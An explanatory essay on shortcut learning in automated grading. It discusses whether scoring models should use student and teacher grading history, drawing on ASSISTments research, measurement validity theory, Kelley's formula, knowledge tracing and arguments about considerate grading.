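# Shortcut Learning in Automated Grading: Scores Predicted from Student and Teacher History Instead of the Answer

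## How a scoring model learns to grade and what counts as a shortcut

Automated grading is the use of computer programs to grade students' work. A program can grade multiple-choice or numerical answers with little more than an answer key. Open-ended work, such as an essay or a written explanation of how a student solved an equation, has no such key, so developers usually train a statistical model, called a scoring model, on grades that teachers have already given. The label is the human grade that the model learns to reproduce and that developers later test it against.

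A label depends on the answer, but one can often guess it fairly well before reading the answer from history, meaning how generously the teacher has marked and how well the student has done so far. A scoring model can use history to look accurate while making little use of what the student wrote. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of success shortcut learning, but people disagree about whether the term applies to grades. Some hold that only the answer may count, others regard a student's record as legitimate evidence, and others think a model should represent history openly and keep it separate from the content of the answer.

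### Two teachers, one input

Suppose two teachers each grade 100 answers as correct or incorrect. Teacher A marks 90 correct and Teacher B marks 30 correct. A model that receives only the teacher's name, and none of the answer's text, predicts "correct" for all of A's answers and "incorrect" for all of B's. It agrees with A 90 times and with B 70 times, so it matches 160 of the 200 grades, or 80%. Predicting "correct" for every answer would match 60%.

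Researchers often report a different figure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), because it does not depend on where one sets the cut-off between a predicted pass and a predicted fail. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-graded answer above a randomly chosen low-graded one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 120 answers marked correct and 80 marked incorrect, which makes 9,600 pairs. The model ranks a pair the right way round when the correct answer comes from A and the incorrect one from B, which happens in 90 × 70 = 6,300 pairs. It ranks a pair the wrong way round when the correct answer comes from B and the incorrect one from A, in 30 × 10 = 300 pairs. In the other 3,000 pairs both answers come from the same pile and tie. So

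AUC = (6,300 + ½ × 3,000) / 9,600 ≈ 0.81.

Within either teacher's class, however, the model gives every answer the same prediction, so every pair ties and the AUC is exactly 0.5. A teacher therefore can't use the model to tell which students understood the lesson, whatever its pooled score.

The example also doesn't show whether A is a lenient marker or teaches the stronger class, because the counts and the 0.81 would be the same in both cases.

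A real case from medicine has nearly the same structure. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on images from both places reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. On images from a third hospital network, in Indiana, it reached 0.815. So the network, unlike the model with two teachers, did extract something from the images, but its pooled AUC also reflected the difference between hospitals. Zech and colleagues checked this by building training sets in which only the gap in pneumonia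 rates varied. A tenfold gap raised the AUC on new images from the same two hospitals but brought no such gain in Indiana.

### ASSISTments and its grades

Much of the evidence about history in automated grading comes from ASSISTments, a free online mathematics platform for American schools. A nonprofit foundation runs it under the sponsorship of Worcester Polytechnic Institute. According to the foundation's own competition entry, MIT Solve's *ASSISTments*, more than 2,000 teachers and 125,000 students used the platform in one year, mainly in grades 3 to 8. The software checks closed questions automatically, while teachers score by hand the questions that ask students to explain their reasoning, from 0 to 4 (full marks).

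The platform prescribes no rubric for those scores. In *The Automated Grading of Student Open Responses in Mathematics*, Erickson, Botelho and colleagues presume that most teachers look for understanding, but say some may reward effort, grammar or completion. Nearly every graded answer was graded by only one teacher, so there is rarely a second grade to compare. Teachers also grade fewer than 15% of the open-response problems they assign, so the labels cover only the work they had the time or a reason to mark.

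More recently, the platform added QUICK-Comments, a tool that suggests a score and feedback for each answer. Teachers can use or ignore the suggestions (Botelho, Baral and colleagues, *Leveraging natural language processing to support automated assessment and feedback*). When a teacher accepts a suggested score, the model's output becomes a label, which complicates the study of human grading. *Disentangling Learning from Judgment* (Borchers, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used grades that teachers gave before such tools were in wide use.

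### From an answer to a predicted grade

Training starts by turning the answer into numbers. The oldest method counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. Erickson and colleagues used a version that gives less weight to words that are common across answers. Most newer models use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so answers with similar meanings have similar lists. Borchers and colleagues represented each answer with 384 numbers.

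The developer then fits a model that maps the numbers to a grade. A common criterion, which Gao, Gales and Knill (2026) set out in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, is the mean squared error

L = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is the human grade for answer i, ŷᵢ is the predicted grade and n is the number of answers. Training adjusts the model until L is as small as it can make it.

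If the two teachers' marks are coded as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, a model with no inputs minimizes L by predicting the overall average, 0.6, for everyone, and its error is 0.24. A model given the teacher's name can predict 0.9 for A's students and 0.3 for B's, which lowers the error to 0.15. L does not distinguish between an improvement that comes from the content of the answer and one that comes from the identity of the teacher who marked it, so training will use both if both are available.

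Some systems grade answers without fitting a model. *Improving Automated Scoring of Student Open Responses in Mathematics*, by Baral, Botelho and colleagues, describes a scorer that converts a new answer into an embedding, finds the closest earlier answer to the same problem, and copies its grade. The new grade therefore reflects the strictness of whichever teacher marked the earlier answer.

The final step is to test the model on grades that were not used in training. Erickson and colleagues divided their data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Borchers and colleagues held back the most recent 20% of the answers, which is closer to real use because a working model grades new answers after training on older ones. To compute an AUC from a scale with several points, they split the grades at the median, so a "high"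 grade in their results is one on the upper side of that split.

In all of these tests, "correct" means "graded correct by a teacher". One of the sample answers that Baral and colleagues print reads, in full, "I counted", and its teacher gave it a 4. Another explains over several lines that one can multiply each number inside a set of parentheses by the number outside and add the results. This correctly describes the distributive property, but it got a 1. The samples come from different problems, and the longer answer may have missed what its question asked, so neither grade is necessarily a mistake. Baral and colleagues decline to call one way of scoring more valid than another. But the test treats both grades as the truth, so a model that gave "I counted" a 1 would be counted as three points off.

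### What makes a feature a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought together in a single account versions of the problem that machine-learning researchers had long studied under separate names, such as dataset bias and covariate shift. It defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as use in the real world. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but does no better than guessing when the shapes can appear anywhere, because it learned location and ignored shape.

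The definition is based on sorting decision rules by how many tests they pass. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut passes both tests and fails only when the data change in some systematic way, while the intended rule passes all three. A test set drawn at random from the same source as the training data, such as a random sample of answers marked by the same teachers, therefore cannot be used to tell a shortcut from the intended rule. More data will not help either, since a million more answers from Teachers A and B would not change the 0.81.

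Student and teacher history does not fit this definition neatly. The star-and-moon network fails as soon as somebody moves the shapes, but a teacher's severity may well last from one year to the next, and students who did well in the autumn tend to do well in the spring. A model that relies on these patterns can keep predicting grades accurately while the school has the same staff and pupils. It goes wrong when a new teacher arrives or a student suddenly improves, but such cases may be too rare to affect its average accuracy much.

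A shortcut also involves a mismatch between the rule a model has learned and the rule its makers intended. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and it is much less clear for grades than for telling stars from moons. The working definition of a shortcut in grading is therefore a feature that predicts the label in the available data but lies outside what the grade should measure. Whether student or teacher history counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose of the prediction. Teacher B's past severity is the right input for forecasting the grade B will give on Friday, but a poor one for reporting how well a student explained a problem.

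### How history gets into a prediction

The most visible way is as a declared input. Borchers and colleagues gave some of their models a teacher prior, the running average of the grades a teacher had given so far, and a student prior, which summarises how well a student had done so far; the teacher prior alone predicted grades far better than the text of the answer did. Erickson and colleagues took a formula from the theory of testing, the Rasch model, in which the predicted grade rises and falls with

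student ability − problem difficulty − teacher strictness + βX.

X is the output of a model that works from the words of the answer, and β is the weight given to X. The "ability" term is estimated from graded work, so it is a form of history. The researchers included it deliberately so that they could fit the formula with and without X and see what the words added to the other terms. Because the term is a declared input, anyone can find it in the model and remove it.

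Removing it may not be enough, because other features can stand in for it. Geirhos and colleagues recount that a hiring tool Amazon developed from past human decisions still favoured men after applicants' names were removed, because it could infer gender from details such as the name of a women's college. In the X-ray study, the network was not given the source hospital, yet a network trained to identify the source was right for 22,050 of 22,062 images from the National Institutes of Health. Written answers could similarly reveal the teacher, for instance through a phrase that one teacher drills into every class. Teachers on ASSISTments choose which problems to assign, so the problem can also indicate who is grading. Borchers and colleagues found that the text of the problem, without any answer, predicted grades slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.560. This is weak evidence of a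 proxy, because some problems are harder than others.

History can also affect the labels before a model is trained. Borchers and colleagues write that labels "may reflect contextual factors beyond the student response itself". For example, a teacher may read a vague answer from a strong student, assume that the student understood, and give it a 4. ASSISTments' *Scoring and Leaving Feedback on Open Response Questions*, a guide for teachers, describes a view that makes it easy to grade a student's answer alongside that student's other answers in the assignment. A model that receives only the text gets a vague answer paired with a high grade. If strong and weak students write vague answers in the same style, the model cannot reproduce the teacher's leniency towards strong students, and the inflated grades look like noise. If strong students have a recognisable style, the model can learn to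 reward that style. Removing history from the inputs does not fix this, and the usual test makes the problem worse, because the test labels contain the same leniency and a model that judged answers strictly on their content would score lower on the test.

Shortcuts based on history differ from surface shortcuts, such as a model's habit of giving higher grades to longer answers. Length is a property of the answer, so a student can change it by writing more, but nothing the student writes will change last term's results. With a declared student prior, two students who hand in identical answers can receive different grades, which a preference for length cannot cause. Proxies are harder to distinguish from surface shortcuts because a proxy is often a feature of the text too. Length could itself be a proxy if strong students tend to write more.

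Gao and colleagues propose a practical test for surface shortcuts, which is to check whether a model's predictions correlate with a feature much more strongly than the human scores do. In the case of the two teachers, the test detects the shortcut in the model that has only the teacher's name, because its predictions correlate with the teacher's identity at 1, while the teachers' own grades correlate with it at about 0.61. But a model that reproduced every grade exactly as A and B gave it would also have a correlation of 0.61, so it would pass the test even though it had copied both teachers' severity.

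## The case for grading on the answer alone

A model that copied every teacher's grades exactly would score perfectly on an accuracy test. Researchers in educational measurement, the field that studies what test scores mean, have long distrusted that kind of success. Yang and three co-authors warned in 2002 that a program in complete agreement with a human grader may have "emulated the personal and situational characteristics" that lead to the grader's errors. Wood, Yao and colleagues (2021) quote the warning in *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring*, a review for the testing company ACT. People who think only the answer should count start from the same worry. They see a grade as a measurement of a piece of work, so the student's record and the teacher's habits don't belong in it, however well they predict the teacher's grade.

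### Validity and irrelevant variance

Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the meaning people give a test's scores, not to the test itself, so the same score can be valid under one interpretation and invalid under another. The construct is the knowledge or skill that a score is supposed to reflect. For a written explanation in algebra, the construct might be how well the student explained why two expressions are not equal.

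Messick, who worked at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), described two main threats to a score's meaning. A test may leave out part of the construct, or its scores may contain construct-irrelevant variance, which includes "excess reliable variance associated with other distinct constructs". Reliable variance is consistent, so it does not average out over many grades as random error tends to. A teacher who marks on a whim adds random error, but one who is strict every week takes roughly the same amount off every grade in the class.

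In Messick's example, a test of subject knowledge uses difficult reading passages, so poor readers get scores that understate what they know. The opposite error occurs when the test is too easy for some students because of an accidental clue or a passage they have already read. Messick was writing about features of the task, but history in a scoring model would have similar effects, since a poor record would lower the score for a good answer and a strong record would raise it for a weak one.

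In the reading example, however, reading ability is relevant if the only aim is to predict a later performance that also requires reading. By the same reasoning, it is legitimate to use history to predict the grade a teacher will give, which is still the goal of much research on automated grading. *TeachGrade* (2026), which describes a system that consults answers teachers have already scored, defines short answer scoring as evaluating a response "to predict teacher-assigned scores". Anyone who believes that only the answer may count would object to this definition regardless of the results.

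Irrelevant variance is a stronger argument against using teacher history than against using student history. A teacher's severity is irrelevant on almost any account of the construct, because a student who moves to a stricter class does not know less algebra. A student's past results depend partly on how much algebra the student knows, so they are evidence of that knowledge. They are irrelevant only if the grade is supposed to describe this one answer. Messick admits that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue", and points out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of a broader construct called mathematical power. The case against using student history therefore depends on a premise about what grades are for, which cannot be established by statistical analysis.

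### What the professional frameworks require

The main professional guidance in the United States is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The 2014 edition includes a comment, which Wood and colleagues quote, that human scores should reflect the student's standing on the construct and not be "influenced by the perceptions and personal predispositions of the scorers". Under the *Standards*, developers of automated scoring should document the theoretical and empirical basis of their algorithms. A joint committee is revising the text, and in 2026 AERA and NCME invited their members to comment on proposed changes to several chapters, including the one on scoring.

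Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, turned such principles into checks for high-stakes tests. Several checks measure agreement with human graders using quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. As Wood and colleagues summarize them, kappa should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human graders. The program's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average, or 0.10 for any subgroup of students. The comparison with a second human grader is rarely possible on ASSISTments.

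A model could use history to pass all these checks, since they compare its scores only with human scores. But Williamson and colleagues also want evidence that the program suits the purpose of the test, that its scores relate sensibly to independent measures and generalize across tasks and test forms, and that the consequences for students are acceptable. The check against independent measures can mislead a careless developer, because scores based partly on a student's past results will tend to correlate well with that student's results elsewhere, which looks like a sign of validity. Under the framework, the program's scores should relate to outside measures in similar ways to the human scores, so a much stronger correlation should count as a warning.

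Later guidance from ETS deals more directly with what a model may use. McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021) write in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* that "predictive accuracy is not sufficient" and point out that reading and mathematics scores often correlate highly although they measure different things. They want differences between automated scores to come from construct-relevant measurements, not "covariates that are unrelated to the construct". They also ask developers to look inside the algorithm to find out what information it uses.

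Most of these authors worked for testing organizations and had in mind tests with rubrics and trained raters. But Messick applied the principles of validity to any way of documenting what people can do, including student portfolios, so they would cover homework too. Even so, the frameworks assume that somebody has written down what the score should measure, and nobody has done that for ASSISTments.

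### One answer under two names

One can state the demand as an equation. Let f be the scoring model, x the answer, q the task, s the student's identity and record, and t the teacher's identity and record. Then

f(x, q, s, t) = f(x, q, s′, t′)

for every answer, every task, and any two students s and s′ and teachers t and t′. In words, if the answer and the task stay the same, the score must stay the same whoever wrote the answer and whoever teaches the class. The equation does not require all students to have the same average score, because some write better answers than others.

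Suppose a task asks whether 3(x + 4) equals 3x + 4, and a student writes, "No. The 3 multiplies the 4 as well, so it's 3x + 12." A model works on the 0–4 scale and computes

score = 0.5 × content + 0.3 × student prior + 0.2 × teacher prior,

then rounds to the nearest whole number. It rates the content of this answer at 4. The teacher's past grades average 2.5.

If Maya, whose past grades average 3.6, submits the answer, her score is 2 + 1.08 + 0.5 = 3.58, which rounds to 4. If Daniel, whose past grades average 1.7, submits the same answer, his score is 2 + 0.51 + 0.5 = 3.01, which rounds to 3. The grade can also change with the teacher. With a teacher whose past grades average 2.0, Maya's score falls to 3.48, which rounds to 3.

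ETS's guidance has a requirement that resembles the equation but is much weaker. McCaffrey and colleagues say that a system should give the same rating when someone submits the same response repeatedly. This checks for computing errors, and this model would pass as long as the name on the answer stayed the same.

### Why the past should not count

A parent who sees a 3 on Daniel's answer will assume that the explanation is missing something. Nothing is missing, so the grade misinforms the parent about the answer. The school may also count Daniel's past twice. If it averages the term's grades, each early failure already lowers the average, and a student prior makes the same failure lower later grades too. A school that wants a summary of the whole term can calculate one from grades that each describe a single piece of work, but it can't easily recover the quality of one answer from grades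 that also reflect the student's record.

Daniel would also have trouble appealing. A student who disputes a grade normally points to something in the work, and the teacher either agrees or explains what is wrong. Madnani and Cahill (2018), in *Automated Scoring*, list among the things test takers want from a score report an explanation of their scores and what they could do to improve them. The true explanation of Daniel's 3 is that earlier grades pulled it down. He might get one of those grades corrected if it was a mistake, but if they were all fair at the time, he can't contest them, and there is nothing in the new answer to revise.

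The last argument is that using a student's history holds back students who improve. Suppose Daniel's average of 1.7 comes from ten answers, and from now on he writes only perfect ones. If the teacher grades them and gives each a 4, he needs 25 of them before the model will give the next one a 4. If the model's own rounded grades go into his record instead, he never gets a 4. Each perfect answer earns a 3, so his average rises towards 3 and his score towards 3.4, which still rounds to 3. A smaller weight on the student prior, or a prior that uses only recent work, would let him get a 4 sooner, or make a 4 possible where it wasn't before. But with any positive weight, a student who has just understood something still gets a lower score than a classmate with a better record who hands in the same answer.

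These arguments apply to grades that students or parents read as judgements of the work. They are much weaker against a private forecast that helps a teacher decide which students to check on first.

### Taking the names away

The obvious remedy is to withhold names and records from the model. Testing organizations do something similar with human graders. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend that programs assign responses to raters at random and tell them as little as possible about the test takers. They also suggest limiting how many of one person's answers a rater sees, to prevent a halo effect, in which the rater's opinion of one answer affects the grade for the next.

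This is easy with a scoring model, since a developer can leave s and t out of the inputs. The model becomes f(x, q), and the equation in the previous section holds automatically. But the equation also holds for a model that infers from the answer or the task who probably wrote the answer and who probably marked it.

Statistics gives a fairly exact account of how much a blinded model can still pick up. A model that minimizes squared error aims at the average grade of all answers that look the same to it:

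E[y | x, q] = Σ P(s, t | x, q) · E[y | x, q, s, t].

Here y is the grade, and the sum runs over all pairs of students and teachers. The first factor is the probability of a pair given the text and the task. The second is the expected grade once the student and teacher are known. Blinding therefore replaces the known identities with the best guess that the text and the task allow.

A model given the teacher's identity predicts 0.9 for Teacher A's class and 0.3 for Teacher B's, a gap of 0.6. A blinded model predicts 0.6 for everyone if the wording and the task give no clue to the teacher. But if each teacher has taught the class a favourite phrase, and the phrase identifies the class correctly 80% of the time, the blinded model predicts 0.78 for answers with A's phrase and 0.42 for answers with B's. The gap is then 0.36, more than half of what it was.

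The choice of task can identify the teacher more reliably than the wording does. If only Teacher B assigns a certain problem, the problem reveals who the teacher is, and the blinded model grades every answer to it as strictly as B does. If a lenient teacher starts assigning the problem next year, the model will grade those students' answers just as strictly.

A stricter rule might close these loopholes by requiring that two answers with the same content get the same score even if their style differs, but someone would have to decide what counts as content. A grader might ignore spelling and tone in a mathematics explanation, but in an essay they may be part of what the teacher is grading, which raises Messick's contentious issue again.

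Blinding still helps. In the example it cuts the gap from 0.6 to 0.36, and the remaining gap is between answers that differ in wording. With blinding, identical answers to the same task always get the same score, so Maya and Daniel would score the same if they wrote the same words. The proxy objection shows that deleting the names is not enough, but it is not a reason to leave them in.

The blinded model will probably agree less well with the teachers, but if only the answer should count, that is no reason to restore the names. Madnani and Cahill make the related point that removing features that add almost nothing to accuracy can still weaken a system's validity if those features measure an important part of the construct. The developer should keep the names in a separate file, because without them nobody can check whether the blinded model treats some groups of students differently.

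### Grades from teachers who knew the student

Hiding student and teacher history from the model doesn't change the human scores it is trained on. McCaffrey and colleagues write that a model can be no better than the human ratings it is trained on and will reflect any biases the raters have. They therefore emphasize assigning answers to graders at random, so that differences between graders are related to students' characteristics only by chance. In a classroom, the grader is the student's own teacher, who knows the student and has usually graded their earlier work. Borchers and colleagues cite regrading studies on ASSISTments in which teachers gave slightly lower scores on average to anonymized work. They also cite an analysis of scoring errors that found strong teacher-level effects even after controlling for features of the answer.

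Anyone who wants to grade on the answer alone has to say what a developer should do with such labels. The developer could have other teachers regrade a random sample of the answers, with names removed, against a written rubric. This costs money, and the new graders may miss things that the class teacher rightly took into account, such as which method the lesson had taught. The developer could also train the model on something other than teachers' grades. McCaffrey and colleagues mention multiple-choice scores as a possible target, but choosing the right option is a different skill from explaining why it is right.

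With only the original grades, the developer can't tell whether one of Maya's vague answers got a 4 on its merits or because she wrote it.

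## The case for using a student's and a teacher's history

People who defend using history would reply that Maya's record is a reason to think she understood, so the teacher may have been right to use it. They argue that past work is further statistical evidence of what a student knows. Separately, they argue that a teacher who allows for a student's effort and circumstances is doing the job properly.

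### One answer as a noisy measurement

A student who understands the distributive property can still explain it badly because the lesson is about to end, and a tired teacher may give the explanation a 2 that would have been a 3 the day before. Classical test theory, a long-established statistical treatment of test scores, represents such accidents by splitting the observed score X into a true score T and an error E. The true score is the average that the student would get over many repetitions of the same measurement. Nobody can observe it, but one can ask how closely observed scores follow true scores in a population of students. The measure of this is the reliability,

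r = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

Lewis (2018), in *An Introduction to Classical Test Theory and Reliability*, assumes that the observed scores of students with the same true score average out to that true score. It follows that the covariance of X and T is just Var(T). Now suppose someone wants to estimate T from X with a straight line, a + bX, and chooses a and b to make the average of (T − a − bX)² as small as possible. The best slope is the covariance divided by Var(X), which is r. The line must also pass through the point where both scores equal their shared average μ, so a = (1 − r)μ. The result is Kelley's formula, after the psychologist Truman Kelley:

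estimate = r × observed score + (1 − r) × prior mean.

The prior mean, μ, is the best guess before seeing the score. The estimate equals the score if r is 1. If r is 0, the score carries no information, so everyone's estimate is μ.

Suppose r is 0.6 and two students, Elena and Sam, each write an answer that scores 2 out of 4. Elena's past scores average 3.2 and Sam's average 1.8. With those averages as the prior means, the estimates are

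Elena: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3.2 = 2.48

Sam: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 1.92.

The gain in accuracy can be large. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, gives the error variance as (1 − r) times the score variance for the unadjusted score, and r(1 − r) times the score variance for Kelley's estimate. When the reliability r is 0.6, the error variance falls from 0.40 to 0.24 of the score variance. The proportional reduction is 1 − r, so history helps most when the answer is least reliable. A one-sentence explanation in a mathematics assignment may be very unreliable evidence of what a student knows.

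A scoring model usually has more than one source of information. *Linear Prediction of a True Score From a Direct Estimate* (Haberman and Qian, 2007) addresses the corresponding problem of predicting a true score from a direct estimate and several derived ones.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Lewis admits that the model's assumptions "certainly do not hold, except for simulated data", but considers the formulas useful anyway. The model assumes that errors are equally large at every true score. This is impossible on a 0–4 scale, because a student whose true score is 4 can never score above 4, so their scores can average 4 only if they never score below it. The model also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. The derivation above doesn't need this, but without it the best estimate may not lie on a straight line.

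Two other conditions matter more for history. The first is that r, which is 0.6 in the example, has to be the reliability among students with similar records. Lewis warns against applying the reliability from one population to another whose scores are more or less spread out. Suppose that in a whole class the true scores have a variance of 0.6 and the errors a variance of 0.4, which makes r 0.6. Students with the same past average resemble each other more, so their true scores might have a variance of only 0.2. Among them r is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or a third, and the estimates become 2.80 for Elena and 1.87 for Sam. A developer who takes r from the whole class will therefore give history too little weight, at least by the standard of squared error.

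The prior mean also has to reflect the student's current level. If students like Sam have learned something since the autumn and now average 2.3, Sam's estimate should be 2.12, and using the old average lowers it by 0.2. An average of only three or four past scores is also unreliable and would need adjusting towards the class average.

Even when every assumption holds, the estimate is better only on average. Brennan points out that it is biased for individuals because it pulls their scores towards the mean. If a student's true score is 3.5, their prior mean is 2 and the scores have a variance of 1, the student's estimates will average 2.9 over many answers. The estimates' mean squared error is about 0.50, compared with 0.40 for the unadjusted scores, so the formula is less accurate for this student. If the scores are normally distributed, it is less accurate for about one student in ten.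 These are the students whose true scores are furthest from what their records suggest, including any who have just improved a lot.

### Kelley's paradox

When everyone has the same prior mean, the formula moves the scores closer together but leaves the students in the same order. Separate prior means can change the order. For example, a student with a past average of 1.6 who scores 3 gets an estimate of 2.44, below Elena's 2.48, although Elena's answer scored one point less.

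In a common version of the formula, the prior mean is the average of a group, such as a school, rather than of the student's own past work. Suppose two students both score 3.5, but one attends a school that averages 3 and the other a school that averages 2. If r is 0.6, their estimates are 3.3 and 2.9. Both students lose points for scoring above their school's average, but the second loses 0.6 and the first only 0.2, because other students at the second school scored lower.

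The statisticians Wainer and Brown call this Kelley's paradox. It is hard to dismiss because ignoring the school also causes errors. If the assumptions hold, students from the second school who score 3.5 have true scores that average 2.9, so reporting 3.5 for everyone overestimates them by more than it overestimates students from the first school. A grader cannot both give equal scores to equal answers and make the errors average zero in both schools unless the schools have the same average or the answer is perfectly reliable.

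Statistics also doesn't settle which group to use. Brennan notes that a person has, in theory, as many estimates as there are subgroups they belong to. Sam is a member of a class, a school and an age group, and each has its own average. Knowing the group also may not help much. In *How Does the Knowledge of Subgroup Membership of Examinees Affect the Prediction*, Haberman and Sinharay (2011) studied subscores (scores on parts of a test) in four testing programs and found that knowing a test taker's subgroup did not improve the prediction of true subscores. The group could matter more for a single classroom answer, which contains much less information than a section of a professional test.

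An individual record is easier to defend than a group average, because Sam at least produced the work behind the 1.8. But the objection about identical answers applies to both.

A teacher's history can enter the formula in the same way, with the class as the group, but a teacher's average depends on both what the students know and how strictly the teacher marks. Teacher B marked only 30% of answers as correct. If B has a weak class, the low average is evidence about the students, and moving an estimate towards it is reasonable. If B is a strict marker, B's grades already understate what the students know, and moving a good grade towards B's average lowers it further. An estimate of the students' knowledge would have to adjust B's grades upward.

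### Knowledge tracing

Developers of teaching software often have to decide whether a student should practise a skill again or move on. Many use knowledge tracing, which covers methods that predict a student's next response from earlier ones. One well-known version estimates the probability that the student knows a skill and updates it after each response with Bayes' rule.

Suppose the probability for one student is 0.4. A student who knows the skill answers correctly 90% of the time, and one who doesn't know it guesses correctly 20% of the time. After a correct answer, the probability becomes

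(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75.

The program then allows for the chance that the student learned from the exercise. If a student who did not know the skill has a 10% chance of learning it this way, the probability that the student now knows it rises to 0.775, and the predicted chance of another correct answer is about 0.74. A second correct answer raises the probability of knowing the skill to 0.94. So a student with an unpromising record needs two good answers to change the program's estimate, while Daniel needed 25 perfect ones to get a 4 from the scoring model with a student prior. The difference comes partly from the numbers in the two examples, but knowledge tracing does have a term for the possibility that the student has learned.

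A classmate who started at 0.8 would reach 0.95 after one correct answer. The same response has led to two different estimates, as it did for Elena and Sam, but neither student has grounds for complaint, because the software marked both answers correct without using either student's record. It used the records only afterwards, to estimate what each student knows and choose the next exercise. If it chooses badly, the student does a few unnecessary problems, and the next responses will correct the estimate.

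### Grading to encourage

There is also a teaching argument for using history, which doesn't depend on accuracy. Gurung, Botelho and colleagues (2022), in *Considerate, Unfair, or Just Fatigued?*, suggest that a teacher may mark up a student who usually does poorly but has clearly worked hard, in the hope that the student will work hard again. They describe this as "an arguably positive example of bias", and several teachers they interviewed did consider motivation when grading. On this view the extra point is deliberate, and a model that has the student's history can learn some of the teacher's reasons for it. Borchers and colleagues cite research on disagreement between human annotators to support a similar idea, that variation among raters often carries information.

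Some evidence suggests that grades affect how students work. Brookhart (2026), in *Changes in K-12 Grading Research Since 2016*, describes a natural experiment in Sweden, where municipalities could for a time choose whether to grade sixth graders. Low-ability students who had been graded did worse in seventh grade than similar students who had not, and their beliefs about their own ability and their need to improve accounted for the whole effect. This is a reason to worry about what a low grade does to a struggling student. But the experiment compared grades with no grades, so it doesn't show that generous grades would have helped.

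Brookhart also reports a comparison of two groups of students who took geometry with the same teacher. In one group, completing homework counted for 15% of the final grade, and in the other only exams counted. The first group completed more homework and did better on the exams. The students were mostly high achievers, so the result may not apply to the students considerate grading is supposed to help.

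Ronni Gura Sadovsky, who teaches philosophy at Trinity University, defends such grading in *Designing the Grade as a Target to Strive For* (Blog of the APA, 2024). Sadovsky compares a grading scheme to the scoring system of a game. Players try to collect tokens because trying is fun, and students can try to collect points because trying makes them learn. On this view, a good scheme motivates students well, and measuring proficiency is a limit on the scheme rather than its main aim. For one kind of essay, Sadovsky gives no credit until the essay meets every requirement, and lets students try again. A zero doesn't accurately measure a nearly successful essay, but it gives the student a reason to fix what is missing.

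This supports grades that do more than measure, but not the use of a student's record. Under the essay rule, two students who hand in the same essay get the same result. The homework rule in the geometry course was also open to every student in the group. In considerate grading, by contrast, the teacher adjusts the grade to the person.

It also tends to move grades in the opposite direction from Kelley's formula. The formula lowers Sam's 2 to 1.92 because Sam's record is weak, but an encouraging teacher might raise it to 3 for the same reason. The two arguments for using history therefore support different models. Some teachers encourage weak students, while others give strong students the benefit of the doubt. If a model is fitted to grades from many teachers of both kinds, the weight on the student prior will be a compromise that may not match what any of them intended.

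The model also lacks most of what a considerate teacher knows. A past average of 1.8 doesn't show whether Sam stayed behind to ask for help or has been looking after a sick parent. Gurung and colleagues measure effort by the time a student spent on an answer, which a developer could add to a model. But a long time can mean hard work, confusion or distraction, and students who learned that time counted could wait before submitting.

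Teachers disagree about whether classroom conduct should affect grades. In a survey that Brookhart describes, some teachers supported this, although current recommendations are against it. Many others wanted grades to reflect achievement only. Under standards-based grading, which reports how well students have met stated learning goals, schools report behaviour and effort separately. Brookhart cites a review by Link and Guskey that found that this and two related principles make grades clearer. A separate mark for effort would let a teacher praise Sam's hard work without telling Sam's parents that the explanation was better than it was.

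Sadovsky accepts a similar limit, writing in the Blog of the APA that course grades may depart from proficiency only at the margins, must not grossly mislead people who read transcripts, and should depend as little as possible on characteristics that students did not choose. Gurung and colleagues likewise worry that a teacher's perceptions of students could affect the opportunities open to them. A teacher who gives one student an extra point out of kindness can keep another student out of an advanced class.

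### Estimating ability and grading a performance

Much of the disagreement comes from using one number both to estimate a student's ability and to grade a piece of work. Any relevant evidence may improve an estimate of what the student knows or can do, but a grade is a judgement of that one piece, so evidence from other work is irrelevant. Brennan draws a related distinction between the two error variances, treating the error in an observed score as measurement error and the error in Kelley's estimate as prediction error. A smaller prediction error therefore does not by itself show that the estimate should replace the score.

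*The Contestant Perspective on Taking Tests* (Dorans, 2012) explains why the person being graded may care about the difference. Test takers can be seen as learners, examinees or contestants, and much of the statistical theory of testing treats them as examinees. Contestants in high-stakes tests want reliable results, but they also want acceptable scoring and clear rules. A coach choosing a relay team can reasonably consider a runner's times from the whole season, but an official timing a race can't, even if the stopwatch is slightly inaccurate and the earlier times would help correct the error.

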